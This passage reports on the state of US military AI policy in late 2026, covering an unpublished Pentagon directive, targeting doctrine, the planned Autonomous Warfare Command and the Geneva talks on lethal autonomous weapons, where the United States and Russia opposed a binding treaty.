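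By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the updated directive, though the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it. The Pentagon did not announce its April targeting doctrine either, and the latest public edition of that doctrine dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the command's main deadlines, and none concerns the directive.

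International rules are also unsettled. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular weapons, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Most countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and the meeting ended without an agreement to negotiate it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.
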